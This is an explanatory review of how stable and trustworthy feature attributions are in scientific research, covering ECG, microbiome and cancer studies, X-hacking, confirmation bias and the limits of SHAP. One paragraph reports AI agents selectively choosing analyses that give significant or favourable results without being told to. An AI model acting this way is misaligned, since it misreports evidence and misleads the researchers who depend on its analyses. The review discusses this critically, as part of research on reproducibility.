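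The result for permutation importance also suggests how many survival-linked genes a list would contain by chance. Its lists were barely more alike than random ones, so any random 100 genes may include close to 29. DeepSHAP would then exceed chance by fewer than ten genes. Results were similar in the comparison with four databases of cancer genes and drug targets. Relevance propagation led with a median of 139.5 matches per list, but the nearly random lists of permutation importance had 122.

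### Heartbeats: which part of the signal matters?

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical signal. Doctors know which parts of an ECG define many diagnoses, so they can use attributions to check whether a network relies on the right part. They can also use attributions to look for unknown signs of disease. In *Signal or noise*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) tested 12 attribution methods on networks for nine diagnoses, using 873,710 ECGs. They trained ten networks per diagnosis, each with different random starting weights. The networks were accurate, with an average AUROC above 0.95 for every diagnosis. AUROC is the probability that a network scores a random patient with the diagnosis higher than a random patient without it.

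Arends and colleagues first compared methods on the same network. Closely related methods could agree almost perfectly. Gradient SHAP and a smoothed form of Integrated Gradients, for example, had a correlation of 0.96. Correlations between methods from different families were uniformly low, so a doctor who switched to a method from another family could be directed to a different part of the heartbeat.

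They then held the method fixed and compared the ten networks for each diagnosis. The paper reports an average correlation of 0.52, but its averages for the individual diagnoses range from 0.54 to 0.62, so the overall figure should be slightly higher. SmoothGrad was the most consistent method, at 0.82. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map, was the least consistent, at 0.29. Stability depended heavily on the method, as it did for the chest X-ray networks.

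SmoothGrad also did best when the researchers disturbed the highest-scoring 30% of each ECG. The AUROC fell to about 0.50, the level of guessing, compared with 0.92 for Grad-CAM. The test may have favoured SmoothGrad, however, because it replaced values with interpolated ones plus random noise, and noise also favoured SmoothGrad in the life-expectancy experiment. When the researchers randomised all the layers of a network for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, SmoothGrad's maps still correlated somewhat with the originals. Part of its consistency may therefore come from the shape of the ECG rather than from what the networks learned.

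A conclusion about a broad region can hold more easily when the attribution method changes than one about a precise sign of disease. Two attribution maps with a correlation of 0.52 may share their main peak and differ elsewhere. But even when every network highlights the T wave, the bump after the main spike of a heartbeat, the sign could be the wave's height, shape or timing. Arends and colleagues recommend treating attributions as exploratory tools, a role better suited to searching for new signs than to approving a device.

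### Gut bacteria: does the form of the data matter?

Researchers also study which gut bacteria distinguish patients from healthy people. Karwowska, Aasmets and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of data transformation and model selection on feature importance*, analysed 24 datasets with more than 8,500 stool samples. They kept the attribution method the same, ranking bacteria by average absolute SHAP value, but expressed the data in eight ways. The simplest, presence-absence, records only whether a species is present, while the others use its amount. They trained random forests, boosted trees and elastic nets on each version.

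The models classified people about equally well with most versions of the data. For random forests, however, only about half of the top 25 bacteria were the same with presence-absence data as with data on amounts. That is well above the 8% or so expected by chance with 300 species, but half of a published list of candidates would still change. Switching from a random forest to an elastic net on the same data also changed about half the list in most cases.

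Random forests produced almost identical lists from the three versions of the data based on amounts: each species' share of the sample, the logarithm of that share, and the arcsine of its square root. A decision tree splits the data at thresholds, so only the order of the values matters, and these three versions put the samples in the same order for each species. The agreement therefore results from how random forests work and does not confirm the biological findings.

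Feature rankings based on presence and on amount differ partly because they address different questions. With each species' share of the sample as input, the models relied more on abundant bacteria such as *Prevotella copri*, which many healthy people carry. With presence-absence data, less abundant species such as *Fusobacterium nucleatum* became more important. Presence-absence rankings would suit a laboratory looking for a bacterium whose mere presence signals disease, while rankings based on shares would suit one studying shifts in the balance of common species.

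The overall disease pattern was more stable than the selection of individual bacteria. When Karwowska and colleagues compared complete SHAP profiles, those for colorectal cancer and intestinal worm infections stood out regardless of the model or form of the data. This supports the claim that these conditions have a recognisable bacterial signature, but it does not show which species in the signature cause disease or which would be shortlisted again in another analysis.

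### How often do studies check?

The studies above are unusual in testing explanations. Arends and colleagues note that clinical AI research routinely uses attributions but rarely evaluates them beyond a few illustrative examples. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Multi-omics Breast Cancer Subtype Prediction and Discovery* (Pilodiya, Hoshyar and colleagues, 2026) examined 59 studies that trained models on several kinds of molecular data to predict known breast cancer subtypes. Only one reported testing its complete model on an independent group of patients. Attributions from the other 58 studies may therefore explain models that do not work for other patients. The review counted unreported checks as missing, so some of these studies may have run checks they did not report.

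Many of these studies also used the same patients. Of the 70 studies in the review, which also include searches for new subtypes, 62 used the same American breast cancer dataset. If two papers highlight the same gene, both results may therefore come from the same patients, in which case the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

The labels can also make a finding look confirmed when it is not. Most of the models predicted PAM50 subtypes, which a laboratory test assigns from the activity of about 50 genes. All 57 studies of these subtypes gave the model gene activity as an input, and Pilodiya and colleagues found none that reported leaving out the genes used in the test. An attribution that ranks those genes highly may be stable and faithful, but it mostly reflects how the test defines the subtypes.

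Other reviews suggest that checks are rare elsewhere in cancer research. *Explainable artificial intelligence in breast cancer detection and risk prediction*, published in 2024, found that researchers used explanations only as a sanity check on their models and did not have cancer specialists evaluate them. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that only 18.8% of the studies it covered used any form of explanation, and most of those used Grad-CAM. In the ECG study, disturbing the regions that Grad-CAM highlighted changed the networks' accuracy less than disturbing those highlighted by any other method.

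## Can analysts choose the explanation that suits their hypothesis?

A scientific paper usually shows one attribution, but its authors may have computed many before choosing it. Three methods with four baselines each, applied to five retrained models, give 60 rankings. If the authors publish only one that fits their hypothesis, readers will overestimate the support for that hypothesis.

In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) gave the name X-hacking to the search for an accurate model whose explanation supports a conclusion chosen in advance. It resembles p-hacking, which means trying several analyses of the same data and reporting only those with a significant result. The paper notes that researchers can p-hack without intending to mislead, whenever they make choices after seeing the data.

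### The odds of finding an expected feature

Suppose a dataset has 20 features, one of them is useless, and a ranking puts them in random order. The useless feature enters the top three with probability 3/20, or 0.15. The probability that it does so in at least one of ten independent rankings is

$$1 - (1 - 0.15)^{10} \approx 0.80$$

Ten independent significance tests at the usual 5% level have a 40% chance of giving at least one false positive, so a place in the top three is easier to get by chance than a significant result in those tests. A vague hypothesis makes chance support even more likely. If any of three features would count as support, a single random ranking puts at least one of them in the top three 40% of the time.

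Real rankings of the same data are correlated, so the true figure is below 0.80. If the ten rankings vary only as much as three independent ones would, the figure is 0.39. Repeating the analysis also can't change every feature's score, because plain gradients and occlusion always give zero to a feature the model ignores. The calculation is most accurate when many features have similar scores.

An attribution chosen because it suits a hypothesis can still describe its model exactly, unlike a p-hacked finding, which may be pure noise. But the analyst is wrong to present that attribution as what the data show when other defensible analyses gave different results.

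### Ways to get a different explanation

*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) lists three ways an analyst can choose an explanation without altering the model or the data: switching methods, changing the settings, or rerunning a random method until it gives the result they want. In a hypothetical example, an organisation wants stricter language requirements for immigrants and has a model that predicts how well immigrants integrate. The organisation could highlight language skills and employment and leave out government support, without saying anything false about the model.

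Most of Goethals and colleagues' examples are counterfactual explanations, which give a change to the input that would reverse the decision. For one rejected credit applicant, one algorithm changed only the bank account and another changed only the applicant's other investments. They consider only deliberate choices and don't measure how much an attribution can change.

### A search for the wanted SHAP result

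Sharma and colleagues tested whether analysts can change the explanation by choosing a different model. They trained a random forest with default settings on each of 23 public datasets with two-class outcomes. For each dataset, they then looked for a model that was at least as accurate but no longer had the forest's most important feature in its top three by average absolute SHAP value. They counted such a model as defensible because an analyst could justify it to a reviewer by its accuracy.

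They began with a standard program that tries many types of model and ways of preparing the data, and selects only for accuracy. They ran it for an hour on each dataset, then checked the SHAP values of the models it found. In about a third of the datasets, no model more accurate than the forest dropped the feature from its top three. In about another third, nearly every more accurate model had different top features. The forest's ranking was unusual in those datasets, and an honest analyst who published the most accurate model would probably have dropped the feature too.

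The direction of an effect could also change between models. In a heart disease dataset, predicted risk fell with height in some models that beat the forest, but rose or stayed level in others.

Sharma and colleagues then used an optimiser to guide the search. It proposed each new model based on the results so far, and its objectives were high accuracy and a low average SHAP value for the chosen feature. The table shows how long it took to push the forest's top feature out of the top three.

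| Time needed | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | breast-w (tumours), ilpd (liver disease), diabetes, blood-transfusion, cardiac-disease, pc1 and kc2 (software defects), wilt (diseased trees) |
| 1 to 6 minutes | climate-model, wdbc (tumours), numerai28.6 (stock market), credit-approval, pc3 and kc1 (software defects) |
| 55 minutes | credit-g (German Credit) |
| Not found within an hour | pc4 and jm1 (software defects), bank-marketing, madelon (artificial data), qsar-biodeg (biodegradable chemicals), adult (census income), Bioresponse (molecules), churn (lost customers) |

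On the heart disease data, the steered search made the top feature look unimportant in 24 seconds. In the unsteered search, the importance of the top three features had hardly changed, and Sharma and colleagues had thought it might be difficult to make the top one look unimportant.

In a longer test, they spent 12 hours on each of 92 features, the top four from every dataset. For 20 of these, the search found no defensible model, which they interpret as robustness to X-hacking. But they define a model as defensible if it is accurate enough, so the search may have failed to match the forest's accuracy rather than failed to change the feature's attribution. The search may also have failed on some datasets because they are large, which leaves time for fewer models. Madelon has 500 features and Bioresponse 1,776, while none of the 15 datasets where X-hacking succeeded has more than 37.

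They also report that steering was three times faster than random search. This figure seems to come from comparing two time differences. Steering reached random search's best result three hours early for most features, and random search reached the steered result 55 minutes early for the rest. The ratio of these differences isn't a ratio of search times, so the table is better evidence of how easy the search was.

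Accuracy was a fairly weak constraint, at least on the small datasets. The test used 200 of the 1,000 applicants in German Credit, so a difference of one percentage point in accuracy is two people.

### Which features can an analyst move?

In simulations, Sharma and colleagues could shift credit between two features that carried the same information without reducing the model's accuracy. The more independent information each feature had, the more accuracy fell when they shifted credit. They conclude that nobody can manipulate SHAP values without changing accuracy if all the features are independent.

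This holds at most for the choice of model, the only choice they tested. In the earlier example of $x_1 x_2^2$, changing only the baseline altered the Shapley values, whether or not the features were correlated. An analyst who can also choose the method and its settings therefore has more control over the explanation than these experiments show.

Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, propose a score for how open a set of similarly accurate models is to X-hacking. For each feature, they calculate the share of the models that have it in their top-k. The score is

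$$1 - \max_j \frac{\text{models with feature } j \text{ in their top-}k}{\text{all models in the set}}$$

They interpret a score of 0 as ruling out manipulation, but it guarantees only that all the models share one top feature. If every model ranks income in its top three and the other two features vary freely, the score is 0, but an analyst can still choose those two.

On 28 datasets, the score was mostly close to zero for AutoGluon, a program that trains and compares models automatically, and clearly higher for its competitor H2O. Woźnica and colleagues used permutation importance for all the AutoGluon models, but a measure based on the network's weights for H2O's neural networks. Some of the disagreement among H2O's models, and so part of the gap between the two programs, may therefore come from the use of different importance measures.

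The same freedom can change a scientific estimate directly. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) used machine learning to estimate how much of the risk of extreme wildfire growth in California is due to climate change. The estimate from their reference model was 32%. Among models with an error within 1% of the reference model's, the estimate ranged from −11% to 48%. When the models also had to pass other standard checks, such as calibration, the range narrowed to 1% to 32%, so a party in a lawsuit could still pick a figure near zero.

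### Stopping at the first plausible result

Sharma and colleagues present no case of X-hacking in published research. Stopping a search too early is probably more common, since it requires no bad intent. Suppose a biologist expects a certain gene to matter, but it is missing from the first ranking. The biologist suspects a poor baseline, changes it and runs the method again. The gene is still missing, so the biologist increases the number of samples, and the gene appears in the top three. The biologist then ends the analysis because the result makes sense.

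Each change was reasonable, but the biologist would not have looked for a fault if the gene had appeared the first time. With up to three independent tries, the probability that a useless feature among 20 gets into the top three rises from 0.15 to 0.39. The paper would describe the last analysis accurately but leave out the earlier ones. The practitioners who chose between conflicting explanations by intuition used the same kind of stopping rule.

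Researchers' prior views can influence results even when several teams have the same data. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) describes a study of immigration and public support for the welfare state. Researchers opposed to immigration tended to conclude that it reduces support, and those in favour tended to conclude the opposite. The paper warns that AI agents, which can write and run an analysis on their own, make it much easier to select an analysis that suits a prior view, and make that selection harder to detect.

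AI agents can also select favorable results without being told to. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) gave AI models data from well-known social science studies. On the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search, yet it chose the same analysis again 2.42 times as often when that analysis was significant. When asked for the most compelling result in an economics dataset, Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently used the same specification. These were ordinary statistical analyses, but an agent could search through SHAP rankings in the same way.

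### Do readers correct for this?

The available evidence suggests that readers question convenient explanations less closely than others, so they are unlikely to offset selection by analysts. In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) asked 153 real-estate experts how much features such as a balcony add to the price of a German apartment, both before and after the experts priced eight apartments. The experts did the pricing with no help, with a model's predictions, or with predictions and SHAP values. Those who saw SHAP values changed their estimates by 299 euros on average, compared with about 166 euros in the other two groups.

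The experts' final answers shifted more with SHAP values that agreed with what they already believed. Each extra euro in a SHAP value went with an extra 0.47 euros in the final answer when the SHAP value had the same sign as the expert's first answer, and 0.30 euros when it had the opposite sign. For beliefs that the experts held with confidence, the figures were 0.45 and 0.15 euros.

Bauer and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that supports an existing belief, and find it concentrated in confident beliefs. The second finding is less certain, because the gap between agreeing and conflicting SHAP values was 0.30 for confident beliefs and 0.11 for the others, a difference of only about 1.6 standard errors. An expert who doubts that SHAP is reliable may also have good reason to discount a value that contradicts long experience. Even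 so, researchers will resist a selected attribution less if it matches what their field expects.

In *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024) ran a field experiment with counsellors at a public employment service, who used a model to judge the risk of long-term unemployment. The counsellors made worse decisions when the explanation conflicted with their beliefs about a feature. Wan and colleagues think the conflict drew attention away from other relevant features.

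### What would catch a selected explanation?

Most of the proposed countermeasures give readers more information about the analysis. They catch different things.

| What readers get | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and seeds for the published result | Invented or hand-edited results | Alternatives that the analyst ran and left out |
| A plan registered before the analysis | Choices made after seeing the ranking | A plan written after a secret trial run |
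| Every variant the analyst tried | A favourable result that most variants contradict | Variants missing from the list |
| The range of results from other defensible analyses | An unusual result, even if the analyst hid the search | A selected result that is also typical |

As a short-term measure, Goethals and colleagues call for rules that make providers disclose the method and its settings. Disclosure limits how freely a provider can change them from case to case, but it doesn't reveal how the provider chose them before publication. Chou and colleagues reach the same conclusion about models. An auditor with the code and data can retrain the published model and get the same result, because the analyst did train it that way.

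Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, tested how hard cherry-picking is to detect. In their example, a provider avoids any explanation that mentions sex, relationship or marital status, but says its rule was to change as few features as possible. The explanations for the first ten people were all consistent with the stated rule, but eight of the first 100 were not. The auditor had the code and the seeds, and an auditor with less access would find the cherry-picking harder to detect.

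Registering the plan in advance removes the choice. With only one ranking, fixed beforehand, the useless feature's chance of entering the top three is 0.15 again. For attributions, the plan would need to specify the rule for selecting the model, the attribution method, its baseline or background data, the number of samples, the seeds and the value of $k$. It should also specify which result would count against the hypothesis. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) suggests stating the range of model settings to be searched, and *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) offers a template that practising researchers tried on an example. *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match* (Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar discipline for reading attributions, in which the user states a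 hypothesis about the model and then tests whether the attributions confirm it.

Registration works best when the data don't exist yet, as in a clinical trial. With a public dataset, an analyst can try many analyses first and then register the one that gave the preferred result. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes this problem in research that uses language models, which anyone can query repeatedly. It proposes registering the analysis for a model that has not been released yet. A biologist could similarly register an attribution analysis for the next group of patients. Chou and colleagues reviewed 54 laws, guidelines and standards and found that registration was not compulsory in any of the fields covered, including peer-reviewed research.

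A full list of variants lets readers count how many rank a feature near the top. A useless feature has an 80% chance of reaching the top three in at least one of ten independent random rankings, but only about a 1% chance of doing so in five or more. As with agreement among methods, the count is misleading if the variants are nearly identical.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that reviewers run their own search over defensible models and plot the results as a histogram. A published SHAP value far out in the tail would justify asking how the authors got it, but it wouldn't prove X-hacking, since an honest analyst can also end up with an unusual model. The histogram depends on which models the reviewer includes, and it can't reveal a selected result that most good models share. Few reviewers have the computing power for such a search, since the original used up to 192 processors. Authors could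 do this with less computation by reporting the results for the models they had already trained. Woźnica and colleagues have released a tool that does part of this by charting feature importance across all the similarly accurate models.

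## Can a feature attribution support or refute a scientific hypothesis?

Suppose a network predicts from the activity of 1,000 genes whether a tumour will respond to a drug, and gene A gets the highest attribution score for one patient. A researcher could take this as evidence for three hypotheses, about the prediction, the model and the world. The hypothesis about the prediction is that A's activity moved the network's output for this patient. The hypothesis about the model is that the network relies on A for patients in general. The hypothesis about the world is that A matters for how tumours respond to the drug, which can mean either that A helps to predict the response or that changing A would change it.

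### The premises between a score and the world

To get from the score to the world, the researcher needs several premises.

| Inference | Premise | What can break it |
|---|---|---|
| From the score to the prediction | The score is close to its target quantity | Too few samples |
| | The target quantity fits the question | An unsuitable method or baseline |
| From the prediction to the model | Other patients' predictions depend on A too | A few unusual patients |
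| From the model to the world | Equally accurate models also rely on A | Correlated genes |
| | The model uses A because A carries information about the response | Suppressor variables, overfitting |
| | The link holds for new patients | Differences between hospitals |
| For a causal claim only | Changing A would change the response | A common cause |

If six premises each held with a probability of 90%, independently of each other, all six would hold only 53% of the time.

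Each kind of instability undermines a different premise. If gene A drops out of the top ten when the software draws new background rows, its score is too noisy to support even the hypothesis about the prediction. If A ranks first with one baseline and twentieth with another, the researcher has to decide which comparison the hypothesis concerns. If A ranks first in one network and a correlated gene B ranks first in another, neither ranking shows which gene matters more in tumours.

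Such a change does not refute the hypothesis about the world either. The other network may not use A because B carries the same information, as happened with the Lasso and correlated genes in the leukaemia experiment. A low score is therefore only weak evidence that a gene is irrelevant.

The other premises can fail even when every rerun, method and retrained network gives the same ranking.

### What SHAP and Integrated Gradients cannot settle

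*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that some attributions can fail to answer even a question about a single prediction. The paper treats the attribution as the data in a hypothesis test. For example, a user might want to know whether the output would change if A's activity rose slightly. The null hypothesis is that the output would stay the same, and the alternative is that it would change by at least a given amount. The user decides whether to reject the null using only the attribution scores.

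The test's sensitivity is the probability of rejecting the null when the alternative is true, and its specificity is the probability of keeping the null when it is true. Bilodeau and colleagues take the lowest value of each across the models that fit the relevant hypothesis. A user who ignores the scores and rejects the null at random 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7, and the two add up to 1 for any rate of random rejection.

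The theorem applies to attribution methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\big]$$

It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. For any complete and linear method, and any sufficiently rich class of models, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

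$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

so in the worst case the user does no better than by guessing.

A model with one feature shows why. Completeness leaves only one possible score, the output at the input minus the average output over the baseline. Suppose the input is 0 and the background data contain the values −2 and 2. Three models behave differently near 0:

| Behaviour near 0 | Output at −2 | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Score at 0 |
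|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises, $f(x) = x$ | −4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Falls, $f(x) = -x$ | 2 | 0 | −4 | 1 |
| Flat, $f(x) = 0$ | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The average output over the background is −1 in every row, so the score is always 1. A user who sees only this score cannot tell whether raising the feature would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. Any test based on the score rejects the null equally often for the flat model and the rising one, so increasing the test's sensitivity reduces its specificity by the same amount. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because a rich class of models includes some in which only one feature has any effect.

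The class is rich enough if it contains functions made of a few straight pieces, like the three in the table. Ordinary neural networks can represent these. The baseline must also include values outside the neighbourhood the user asks about. Linear models are not rich enough, because if the user knows the model is linear, the score and the distance from the baseline together give the slope.

SHAP can still answer some questions despite the theorem. In the one-feature example, the score is exactly how far the output lies above the average. The theorem is also about the worst case, and networks trained on real data may behave better than models built to defeat the test. Plain gradients, which are not complete, do distinguish the three models, with slopes of 1, −1 and 0. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients always detect sensitivity to small enough changes, but gradients can fail when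 the change is larger.

The paper also looks beyond the worst case, at the models $f(x) = ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. It reports that the score and the slope have opposite signs for a quarter to a half of these models. For $n = 2$ and a baseline with mean 0 and variance 0.6, the score is $0.4a - 1$ and the slope is $2a - 1$, so the signs differ when $a$ is between 0.5 and 2.5, about 30% of the time. The result depends on the baseline more than the paper's wording suggests. A single baseline value of 0.8 also meets the stated condition, but the signs then differ only about 2% of the time.

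Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, ten for each of five tabular and three image datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attribution scores predicted the direction and size of the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

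This poor result comes partly from the experiment's assumption that a high score means raising the feature would raise the output. That assumption fails even for $f(x) = x$, where an input below the average has a negative score although the output rises with the feature. Some researchers do interpret scores in a similar way, though. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival. But a model can depend heavily on a feature that scores zero, as the blood sugar example showed.

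Their remedy is to ask the model directly. To find out whether a small rise in A would change the prediction, the researcher changes A in the input and runs the model again. If the output changes by at most $L$ per unit of the feature, they calculate that $n$ random queries within a distance $\delta$ detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$ with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

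and never report an effect that is not there. With $L = 1$, a 5% change in the feature and a 1% change in the output, five queries give a probability of 92%. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, and ten features take roughly 20,000 queries. For one gene at a time this is cheap, and the researcher needs no attribution. But the answer is still about the network, not about tumours.

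### A high score for a variable that predicts nothing

A laboratory measures a blood marker with an instrument whose readings drift from day to day. The reading is $x_1 = s + d$, where $s$ is the true level of the marker and $d$ is the drift. The laboratory also measures a blank sample without the marker, which gives $x_2 = d$. The outcome depends only on $s$, and the drift is unrelated to it. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, use these two equations to show how a suppressor variable works. The best model subtracts the blank from the reading:

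$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - x_2 = s$$

The blank is the suppressor. It doesn't help predict the outcome on its own, but the model needs it to remove the drift from $x_1$.

Suppose the marker and the drift both average zero, and a patient has $s = 1$ and $d = 3$, so the readings are 4 and 3. With the average as the baseline, SHAP with marginal filling, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and Gradient times Input all give the scores (4, −3). These scores are the same on every run and for any retrained model that predicts the outcome perfectly. They are also faithful, because returning either reading to its average would change the output by exactly the size of its score. But a researcher would be wrong to conclude from them that the blank reading is a marker of disease. Conditional filling reduces the blank's share of the credit but does not remove it.

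Gjølbye and colleagues mention a similar risk in epilepsy research. A model may predict seizures from one brain region and use a second, unaffected region to cancel noise. An attribution would highlight both regions, and a neurologist might then study the wrong one.

For linear models, an existing method scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output instead of by its weight. In the laboratory example, the blank's covariance with $s$ is zero, so its score is zero. Gjølbye and colleagues extend this method to nonlinear models. They fit a local linear model, for instance with LIME, and then measure how each feature varies with that local model's output among similar rows of training data. They tested this in a simulation where the outcome depended on two signals and a third variable carried only noise. LIME, KernelSHAP and gradients gave the noise variable substantial scores,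 while the new method gave it a score near zero.

The corrected score suits a researcher looking for signs of disease. But it would mislead an engineer who wants to know which measurements the model needs, because the model fails without the blank.

### Watermarks that stand out whatever the model learned

In *Feature salience* (February 2026), Clark, Oliveira and colleagues tested whether attributions distinguish informative features from merely conspicuous ones. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs using three versions of a set of photographs. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so it helped to predict the class. In the second, half of each class had the watermark, so it carried no information about the class. The third had no watermarks.

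The networks in the informative condition used the watermark. Their AUROC was 0.92 on similar data but fell to 0.79 on data where the watermark was uninformative. Clark and colleagues then compared the same test images with and without the watermark using five attribution methods: Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP, two versions of relevance propagation, and Deconvolution, an older method that passes signals back through the network. They divided the average attribution score in the watermarked area by the average over the whole image.

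This ratio was about 2 when the watermark was present and about 1 when it was absent, in all three training conditions. The presence of the watermark explained 45 to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training explained only 2 to 3%. An edge-detection filter, which doesn't use any network, also highlighted the watermark.

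These results weaken a well-known case for feature attribution. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues used relevance propagation to explain a network that recognised horses. The map highlighted a photographer's watermark that appeared mainly on horse pictures, and many people took this as proof that attributions reveal what a network has learned. Using the same settings for relevance propagation, Clark and colleagues found that the map highlighted the watermark even when the network had never seen it in training.

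They also inverted the colour encoding, so that dark pixels had high values and bright ones low values. The pictures and the networks' accuracy stayed essentially the same, but with Gradient SHAP and one version of relevance propagation, the watermarked area now scored lower with the watermark than without it. One would expect this from methods that multiply by the input or by its distance from a dark baseline, just as Gradient times Input could never highlight the black ball.

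Clark and colleagues conclude that low-level properties of the image largely determine the scores, independently of the model. They have strong evidence that the scores do not distinguish informative watermarks from uninformative ones, but weaker evidence that the scores misdescribe the networks. A network trained without watermarks may still respond to one, and the AUROC of these networks fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test images had the watermark. A network trained with uninformative watermarks may use the watermark's pixels to subtract it from the image of the animal beneath, which would make those pixels suppressors. In both cases, a high score for the watermark could describe the network correctly. Comparing each score with the change in output when the watermark is removed would help to settle whether it does.

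Five methods and many retrained networks all highlighted the watermark, but a scientist could learn almost nothing from this agreement about whether the watermark was related to the class. A bright, sharp-edged structure in a medical scan could receive high scores in the same way.

### Findings or leads?

Philosophers and scientists disagree about how far these problems limit the scientific use of post-hoc explanations, which researchers compute after training a model. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that such explanations can contribute to knowledge even though they only approximate the model, just as scientists often learn from simplified models they know are partly false. Oh calls this standard "bounded factivity", meaning that an explanation can be true within stated limits. The knowledge comes from a cycle in which the explanation suggests a hypothesis, specialists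 interpret it, and new measurements test it.

Oh's main case is a study by Klein, Ziegler and colleagues of pancreas tissue from people with type 2 diabetes. Research on the disease has focused on beta cells, which make insulin. The best network relied more on two other cell types and on nerve structures, and the explanations also highlighted fat cells. The researchers then measured the distance between fat cells and the islets, the clusters of hormone-producing cells. After adjusting for age, sex and body mass index, they found that this distance was significantly shorter in people with diabetes.

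The explanation was useful because the researchers used the attribution to decide what to measure, but the evidence comes from the distances they measured. If they measured the same tissue that had suggested the idea, the test was less independent than one on new donors would have been. Oh acknowledges that the argument rests on a single case and that the paper gives no way to measure how much approximation is acceptable.

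Oh also answers the objection that people read what they expect into explanations. Human experts are biased too, Oh argues, and science has developed methods to manage this. That is true, but it supports using attributions only where those methods are applied.

Oh and Jin (2026) state the limit more sharply in a later paper, *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. A scientist can check that a model is reliable, meaning that its predictions match the outcomes, and that an explanation is faithful to the model. Neither check compares how the model works with how the phenomenon works. They argue, using three cases, that even perfect results on both checks would therefore not justify a claim about the phenomenon's mechanism.

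The easiest case to detect is in DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), which studied networks that diagnosed COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The attributions highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. Swapping these markers between images changed the predictions, so the attributions were faithful. But the markers predicted the disease only because the positive and negative images came from different sources, and the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

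Testing a network on data from more hospitals can't reveal that it relies on a false clue if that clue holds everywhere. Suppose sick patients always lie differently on the table from healthy ones. A network that uses posture would then make the same predictions in every hospital as one that uses the lungs. A sick patient in a healthy patient's posture would distinguish the two networks, but researchers would have to produce such a case on purpose, so they must already suspect posture.

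Even if a model matches the phenomenon for every possible input, another model could compute the same outputs by different internal steps, and a perfect explanation of either would not show which steps occur in nature. This argument is convincing for claims about mechanisms, but less so for claims about which inputs matter, which Oh and Jin also include. If a model gave the right outcome even when experimenters set the inputs by hand, changing its inputs would show how the real outcome responds to each. But observational data can't establish that a model has this property.

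Oh and Jin still allow an explanation to suggest how a phenomenon might work. Even this requires an outside check, such as an existing theory, evidence from a better-understood system or a feasible experiment. Otherwise researchers cannot tell a promising feature from a quirk of the training data.

In *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science*, Mengaldo (2024) treats explanations as a starting point for scientific investigation. Scientists compare the data that a model relied on, called the "machine view", with what they and others in their field already believe. Where the two differ, they look for a reason, which may lead to a discovery. Mengaldo requires the machine view to be accurate, reproducible and understandable, and assumes that the model has learned causal relationships and predicts at least about as well as existing theory.

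The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the model is causal, but a scientist who already knew this would have answered the hardest part of the question. Mengaldo acknowledges that the patterns may be spurious and that explanation methods may give more than one answer. Multiple answers are a particular problem for this proposal because a surprising machine view is supposed to start an investigation. If the surprising result disappears with another baseline, scientists may spend months trying to explain an effect of a software setting.

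A feature's high rank is a useful lead to the extent that real causes reach the top of the list more often than other features do. Suppose one gene in 100 really influences the drug response, and such genes are three times as likely as others to reach the top ten. A gene in the top ten then has about a 3% chance of being a real cause, which may justify a cheap experiment but not a claim of discovery. If a new seed or baseline reshuffles the list at random, the factor of three shrinks towards one and a high rank is no longer a useful lead.

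### Measures that use the true outcome

SHAP scores depend only on the model's outputs, so they would be the same if every prediction were wrong. Testing a hypothesis about the world requires a measure that also uses the observed outcomes. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) blame much of the confusion on mixing up auditing a model's behavior, even for unrealistic inputs, with using the model to learn about a phenomenon. They advise scientists to start with a precise question about the data, check that an ideal model could answer it, and only then choose a method.

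*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) separates the main questions about association. A doctor may ask whether a biomarker predicts a disease by itself, whether it improves a prediction based on all the other biomarkers, or whether it improves one based on a chosen few. Each score can answer at most one of these questions.

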